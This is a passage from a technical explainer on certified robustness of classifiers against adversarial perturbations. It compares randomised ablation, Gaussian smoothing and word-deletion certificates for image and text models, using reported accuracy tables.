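The usual dropout rates are also too low for a guarantee. The Toronto experiments kept each input with probability p = 0.8, so 80% of the children see any given pixel. Changing a single pixel then gives Δ = 0.8, and the guarantee would require a vote share above 0.5 + Δ = 1.3, which is impossible. Δ must be below 0.5, so each child must see less than half of the image even if the attacker changes only one pixel.

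*Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to dropout for making networks robust to perturbed inputs. The method averages the outputs of neighbouring filters inside the network and trains the network on images with added Gaussian noise. The paper reports substantial gains in accuracy under AutoAttack, but the method has no provable guarantee.

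### Pixel dropping without a certificate

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, had already proposed a defence that deletes most of an image, but they measured its robustness only with attacks. They deleted each colour value independently, at a rate that varied randomly between 0% and 100% during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.0% with 90% of the values deleted, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images.

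They attacked the network with PGD, averaging gradients over ten random deletions, and allowed changes to 3% of the pixels, or about 31 in a CIFAR-10 image. The defence averaged ten predictions and rejected images on which the average was too uncertain. At high deletion rates, accuracy under attack was about as high as on clean images. Robustness to l2 and l-infinity attacks also improved.

These results go well beyond what the counting argument can prove. With 90% of the values deleted, Δ is 1 − 0.9^r, which passes 0.5 at seven changed values, so even a unanimous vote could not guarantee anything against 31 changed pixels. The real robustness may exceed the guarantee, as it probably does for Levine and Feizi's classifier, or the attack may have been too weak. The attack averaged each gradient over ten random deletions. At a 90% rate, all ten delete a given colour value 35% of the time, so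 each averaged gradient had no information about roughly a third of the image. An attack with several hundred deletions per step would have been a better test.

### Gaussian noise and l2 changes

Randomised ablation is based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for l2 changes when the noise is Gaussian. Each value in the image receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a vote share q, no change with an l2 size below

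R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the result, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Here every child sees the attacker's change, so the reason given in step 2 for some votes being safe does not apply. The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the change. Almost any noisy copy of the altered image could also have come from the original, with nearly the same probability. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier that loses the most votes when the image shifts by δ is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Its vote share falls from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share to 0.61 at worst, and R is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote share alone cannot support a larger guarantee.

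Dropout on a hidden layer produces almost no overlap of this kind, because it either sets each activation to zero or multiplies it by a fixed number. If the attacker shifts the activations even slightly, the surviving units take values that the original image could never produce.

Cohen and colleagues reported the following results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each limit:

| l2 limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
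|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image, had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds.

### What the guarantees leave out

Randomised ablation gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. Every child then contains changed pixels, so Δ = 1 however small the changes are. The l-infinity attacks that researchers use most often are of this kind.

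Gaussian smoothing covers such attacks only when they are very small. An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. Rice and colleagues allowed changes of up to four levels in their ImageNet experiments.

Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the number of changed pixels grows. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports certified accuracies for randomised ablation when an attacker can change any 25 pixels, as many as a 5 × 5 sticker covers. The best results were 13.28% on CIFAR-10, with 25 pixels kept, and 7.58% on MNIST, with 5 kept. At the settings that gave the best medians in Levine and Feizi's experiments, certified accuracy was zero.

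An attacker may also be able to make the classifier abstain, because a change within the certified limit can push the winner's share so close to one half that the samples may not show a clear winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a larger margin if this is a concern.

Some methods certify robustness to a few changed pixels without deleting inputs at random. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a tighter bound by Jia and colleagues for randomised ablation, and proposes a classifier with no randomness. The classifier stores labelled boxes in the space of images and chooses the box that the image could reach by changing the fewest pixels. If the nearest box with a different label is m pixels further away, any attack on fewer than m/2 pixels fails. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*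 (2025) certifies ordinary networks, which see the whole image. Its tests cover small networks and only three to five changed pixels.

### Deleting words from text

The strongest recent results for random deletion come from text, where an attacker usually changes a few words. RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, hides a random selection of words in each of many copies of a text and takes a majority vote over the predictions. *MaskPure* (2024) reports RanMASK's results on sorting news articles by topic. With 40% of the words hidden, accuracy was 96.2% and the median guarantee covered one changed word. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 91.1% and the median guarantee covered five. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to ranking documents.

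RanMASK's guarantee covers only replaced words. Randomly deleting words instead of hiding them extends the guarantee to inserted and deleted words, because texts of different lengths can become identical once enough words are removed. CERT-ED does this at a fixed rate. However, at a deletion rate of 90%, r replaced words give Δ = 1 − 0.9^r, so the guarantee can never cover more than six edits.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ceiling by deleting a larger share of longer texts. The basic version keeps roughly the same number of words whatever the length, for example about 23 words of a film review with 230 words or more. An optimised version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number to keep in each range of lengths. The experiments used 5,000 samples per text and 95% confidence. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of certified edits in brackets,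 counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | No deletion | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 69.25% | 57.15% (0.61) | 58.57% (0.75) | 56.98% (0.99) | 56.22% (0.77) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.48% | 86.87% (2.33) | 88.26% (2.35) | 87.99% (2.86) | 88.06% (2.77) |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.02% | 97.65% (5.09) | 97.81% (5.03) | 97.73% (6.25) | 96.93% (12.35) |
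| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.16% | 97.91% (4.83) | 98.20% (4.94) | 97.88% (5.65) | 95.09% (10.69) |

Deletion works best when a long text contains many clues to its class, as spam does. AdaptDel+ certifies robustness to an average of about 12 edits in emails that average 228 words, and loses about one point of accuracy. Choosing among five possible star ratings depends on finer distinctions. On that task, every method loses more than ten points of accuracy and certifies robustness to less than one edit on average.

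Mild deletion helped generalisation more than robustness. When Huang and colleagues lowered AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 50%, it classified film reviews with 94.64% accuracy, higher than without deletion, but certified robustness to an average of only 0.34 edits. At a minimum rate of 95%, the average rose to 4.26 edits and accuracy fell to 85.25%. The spam and news classifiers were also slightly more accurate with the 50% minimum than without deletion, though part of the gain may come from the majority vote.

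Edit distance is a crude measure of how much a text has changed. Inserting "not" into a short review can reverse its meaning, but a classifier certified against one edit would still give its old answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

Some published certificates have been wrong in practice. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RanMASK and a related method on mixture-of-experts language models, which process each piece of text with only a few of their many sub-networks. On a film-review task, standard attacks that stayed within the certified limit changed the answer for more than 30% of certificates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the routing, because changing a word can also change which sub-networks run. Their own method, which also certifies the routing, had no violations but took about twice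 as long to run.

Levine and Feizi's proof holds for any fixed function of the input, including a network that chooses its own sub-networks, so routing alone cannot explain the violations if the certificates follow that proof. The cause is more likely to be how the certificates were calculated or tested. For example, *MaskPure* reports that RanMASK's calculation approximates a term in its bound, which can make a certificate overstate robustness.

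Certification is still slow, although deleting words makes each run of the network shorter. AdaptDel+ takes about 2 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 9 to 15 seconds for RanMASK. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a faster substitute trained to imitate the full certificate. The method limits how often the substitute wrongly approves an input on average but, unlike the full certificate, does not guarantee the result for each input.
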